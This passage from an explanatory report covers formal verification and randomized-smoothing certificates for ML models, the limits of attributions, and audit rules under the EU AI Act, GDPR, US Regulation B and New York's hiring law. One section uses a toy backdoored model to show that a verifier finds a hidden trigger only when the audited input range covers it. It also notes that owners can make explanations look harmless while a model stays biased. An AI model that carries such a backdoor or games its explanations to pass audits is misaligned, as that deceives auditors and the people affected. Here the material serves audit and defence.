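| 0 to 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Programs called verifiers do this automatically. They also use tighter bounds that account for how each quantity depends on the input. In a ReLU network, they often split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is active, and 20 undecided ReLUs give more than a million combinations. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. A timeout is not evidence that the model is vulnerable.

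### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It builds a new classifier that runs the original on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the original gives the top answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the new classifier's answer can't change within a straight-line distance of:

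R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. This overlap limits how far the top answer's probability can fall. In the worst case, it falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, moving the input by 0.5 can lower the probability only to 0.61, so the answer still wins. The win is no longer guaranteed once the distance reaches R = 0.64.

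The exact value of p is unknown, so it has to be estimated. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.91. Unlike an interval proof, this kind of certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a hospital certified the smoothed version but used the original on patients to save computing time, it would have no guarantee for those predictions.

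In a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 1.23 allows each pixel to change by only 0.0055 if the change is spread evenly. That is about one and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Turning the 500 pixels of a hospital tag from black to white moves the image by √500, or about 22. The certificate does not cover that change, so a model can be certified at this radius on every X-ray in a test set and still diagnose pneumonia from the tag.

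### What verifiers can handle

On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test images. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying. These figures are averages over test images, and each certificate covers only inputs near one image.

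Verifiers that analyse the network itself give firmer guarantees but usually only work on smaller networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The networks in that competition have included collision-avoidance controllers for aircraft, image classifiers and small vision transformers, all far smaller than today's leading language models. The difficulty also depends on the set of inputs to be covered, so a verifier may succeed on a large network when only a few inputs can vary and fail on a small one when the set is wide.

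This helps auditors of lending and hiring models somewhat, because a model with thirty columns of tabular data is much easier to verify than an image classifier, and the most useful properties to verify often involve changing only one or two columns.

### Certificates of fairness

One fairness property that can be certified is that changing a protected attribute, or a suspected proxy, never changes the decision. In the loan model from the start of this report, living in the east costs 0.03. Consider everyone with debts above $10,000. The model's output before the deduction for neighbourhood is 0.58 minus 0.01 for every $2,000 by which income falls short of $40,000. Neighbourhood matters only if this number is above 0.50 but no higher than 0.53:

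| Income, for applicants with debts above $10,000 | Decision in the west | Decision in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $24,000 | Refused | Refused |
| Above $24,000, up to $30,000 | Approved | Refused |
| Above $30,000 | Approved | Approved |

The top and bottom rows are certificates, and the middle row describes exactly whom the deduction harms. The applicant with an income of $20,000 had a neighbourhood score of −0.03, which did not show where the affected group began or ended.

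A certificate about race would be less useful. The loan model doesn't take race as an input, so changing race with everything else fixed can never change its output. This is easy to prove for every applicant, but the proof would hold even if everyone in the east belonged to one race. To prove something about discrimination through proxies, somebody must first decide which other features would change along with race, and by how much, because a verifier can't work that out from the model.

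Gaps in approval rates need another kind of guarantee, because they depend on who applies. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 past applicants at random from each of two groups and finds approval rates of 60% and 55%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the true gap between 2 and 8 percentage points with at least 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to the population she sampled. It doesn't cover next year's applicants if they differ from past ones, and it guarantees nothing to any individual.

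Attributions provide neither kind of guarantee. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanation methods with access only to a model's outputs can't certify that the model applies the same reasoning to every group.

### What a certificate leaves out

A valid certificate can still miss a defect because it covers too small a set of inputs or certifies the wrong property.

Whether certification can reveal a backdoor depends on the set of inputs it covers. The backdoored model from the discussion of attacks computed f = x + 10 · max(t − 0.5, 0), where t is the strength of the trigger. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the output stays below 1 whenever x is at most 0.5. If she lets t vary only between 0 and 0.3, the proof succeeds and she learns nothing about the backdoor. If she extends the range of t to 1, the proof fails, and a verifier could return t = 1 as a counterexample, with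 an output of 5.5.

A verifier can find a trigger that no one has supplied, which an attribution can't do, but only if the auditor specifies a set of inputs broad enough to contain it. For an image classifier, that set might have to include images with a small patch of any colours at any position. Proving robustness to all of these is much harder than proving robustness to faint noise.

A model that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust, because no change to the input alters its decision. It also approves both groups at the same rate, zero. A medical model can be robust to changes that ought to matter. If a small tumour alters an X-ray by less than the certified distance, the certificate guarantees that the model would give the same diagnosis with or without the tumour.

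Logic-based explanations also guarantee a decision, and they too inherit any mistake in what counts as a possible input.

### Certified attributions

Researchers have also certified attribution maps, as Anani, Lorenz and colleagues did in 2025 with randomized smoothing. They made many noisy copies of an image, computed a map for each copy, and labeled the highest-scoring pixels important and the rest unimportant. If a large enough majority of the copies agreed on a pixel's label, that label was guaranteed to stay the same for any image within a certain distance of the original.

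This is a useful property, because small changes to an image can otherwise rearrange a map without affecting the prediction. It concerns the map's stability, however, and not the quality of the model. Consider a linear pneumonia model:

f = 0.1 · lung + 0.9 · tag

The model's gradient is (0.1, 0.9) for every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable, but the model is still terrible. Stability also doesn't make a map faithful, since a method that returned a blank map for every image would pass any stability test.

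A decision can also be provably robust when its explanation is not. Suppose a model approves an applicant when the larger of x₁ and x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the applicant is at (1.00, 0.99). If each feature can move by up to 0.2, the larger one stays at or above 0.8, so the model still approves. But the gradient attribution is (1, 0), and raising x₂ by 0.02 changes it to (0, 1).

### What the EU AI Act requires

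Legal approval relies on documents and measurements much more than on proofs. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without meeting the new requirements.

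**Transparency.** The companies that develop the systems (providers) will have to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. Attributions are one way to comply, and the AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists several parts of the article for which explanation techniques can supply information.

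Caraker and colleagues argue that a provider should also disclose when feature rankings flip after retraining, since the Act requires disclosure of known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. That seems reasonable if deployers are expected to act on the rankings, but the argument is weaker if the provider never shares them.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used, so they have to measure accuracy and can't substitute an attribution. They must also take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article doesn't require a mathematical certificate or set a minimum radius or maximum error rate. It leaves how to measure robustness to benchmarks that the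 Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The 2026 amendments deem a high-risk system to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions there. This presumption reduces paperwork but is not evidence about any particular attack.

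Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To compare outcomes between groups, they need to know who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The amendments therefore include a new Article 4a, already in force, that allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias. This permission also covers deployers and systems that aren't high-risk, without obliging them to look for bias.

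A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't suffice. It must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, and no other party may have access to it. Read literally, the ban on access could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the company's comparison. An auditor might have to send the company code to run, or collect separate data.

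Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must go through a conformity assessment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Act's requirements. For lending and hiring, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", in which no outsider takes part. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, following the procedure set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

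Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Medical devices follow the procedures in their own legislation, which often involve a notified body too. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to lending and hiring, taking into account how well internal control has worked.

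The documentation for any of these procedures can include an attribution, for instance to explain why the provider tested a particular shortcut. Presenting the attribution as the result of that test would be misleading.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Retraining can change which features a model relies on without changing its accuracy, so a provider could stay within its plan and still end up with a model that uses a new proxy. Repeating the counterfactual tests after each update would catch this if the tests include that proxy.

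### Explaining one decision in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems adversely affects them and has legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A SHAP table could help explain the main elements but not the system's role, because it doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed the output or could have overruled it.

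Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments didn't postpone it, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations they don't address keep their original dates. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it isn't clear what a refused applicant could demand before December 2027.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. For automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

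The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests.

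The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual test, not an attribution. It would be useful for the refused loan applicant to know that the bank would have approved her with debts of $10,000 or an income above $30,000, and that moving to the west would have made no difference. The table of scores (−0.10, −0.12 and −0.03) contains none of these facts. A lender might satisfy a court by sending only attribution scores and a clear account of the procedure, but the counterfactual statements are closer to what the Court described.

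The ruling concerns the explanation owed to one person. It doesn't require a lender to compare how it treats different groups.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit have for decades been entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

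The official commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. For a model that adds up separate contributions, these differences from the average are marginal SHAP scores with two different baselines.

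The choice can change the answer. Here are invented averages for the loan model:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Debt | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Neighbourhood | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The applicant's main problem is debt if the lender compares them with everyone, but income if it compares them with people who barely got a loan, because nearly all of those people have high debts too. Under the commentary, a lender can use either method, or others that give substantially similar results, so it can comply with the rule and still have some freedom over which reason comes first.

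Attributions fit this legal setting best, because the law requires the lender to give the factors behind one decision and allows a comparison with an average. The lender must still check that the scores are faithful to the model it used, because the reasons it gives must be the actual ones. If the model relies on many interactions between factors, a list of separate factors may also not show that only a combination of them led to the refusal.

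Caraker and colleagues worry that the reasons in such notices depend on the random seed. But their theorem covers rankings for a whole model, while a notice concerns one applicant and the model used to refuse them. A notice can be correct for that model even if another training run would have produced a different reason. The applicant may still find it arbitrary, with some justification.

Regulation B is less demanding than the Court of Justice's suggestion in one respect, since a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would have reversed the decision. For example, "length of residence" can be an acceptable reason even if the notice doesn't say that the residence was too short. Even many accurate refusal notices don't show whether the lender approves equally qualified people from different groups at the same rate, because checking that requires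 data on outcomes.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bases its audits on outcomes. An employer can't use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

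The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. Dividing a category's rate by the highest rate gives its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / highest selection rate

If an employer's tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.60. Attributions aren't needed to calculate this ratio and can't replace it, since it would still be 0.60 even if the SHAP score for sex were zero. They could help the employer afterwards by suggesting which features contribute to the gap.

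The audit that Local Law 144 requires doesn't cover age or disability, and its calculation doesn't account for who was qualified. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 18 of them are men, the tool still strongly favours men. An auditor who wants to know how the tool affects people should compare the groups at the cut-off the employer uses.

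### Who can run the tests

The survey by Popoola and Sheppard describes how an owner can make a model's explanations look harmless while it stays biased. Auditors therefore need independent access to the model and their own tests.

The law provides this access unevenly. Under the 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally oversee a bank's credit model.

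Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request a system's documentation through those national authorities. If the documentation contains only the provider's own attributions, these bodies can't tell how often the model refuses reliable applicants from each group. They would also need the model's decisions, each applicant's group, and repayment records, but repayment records exist only for applicants who got a loan.
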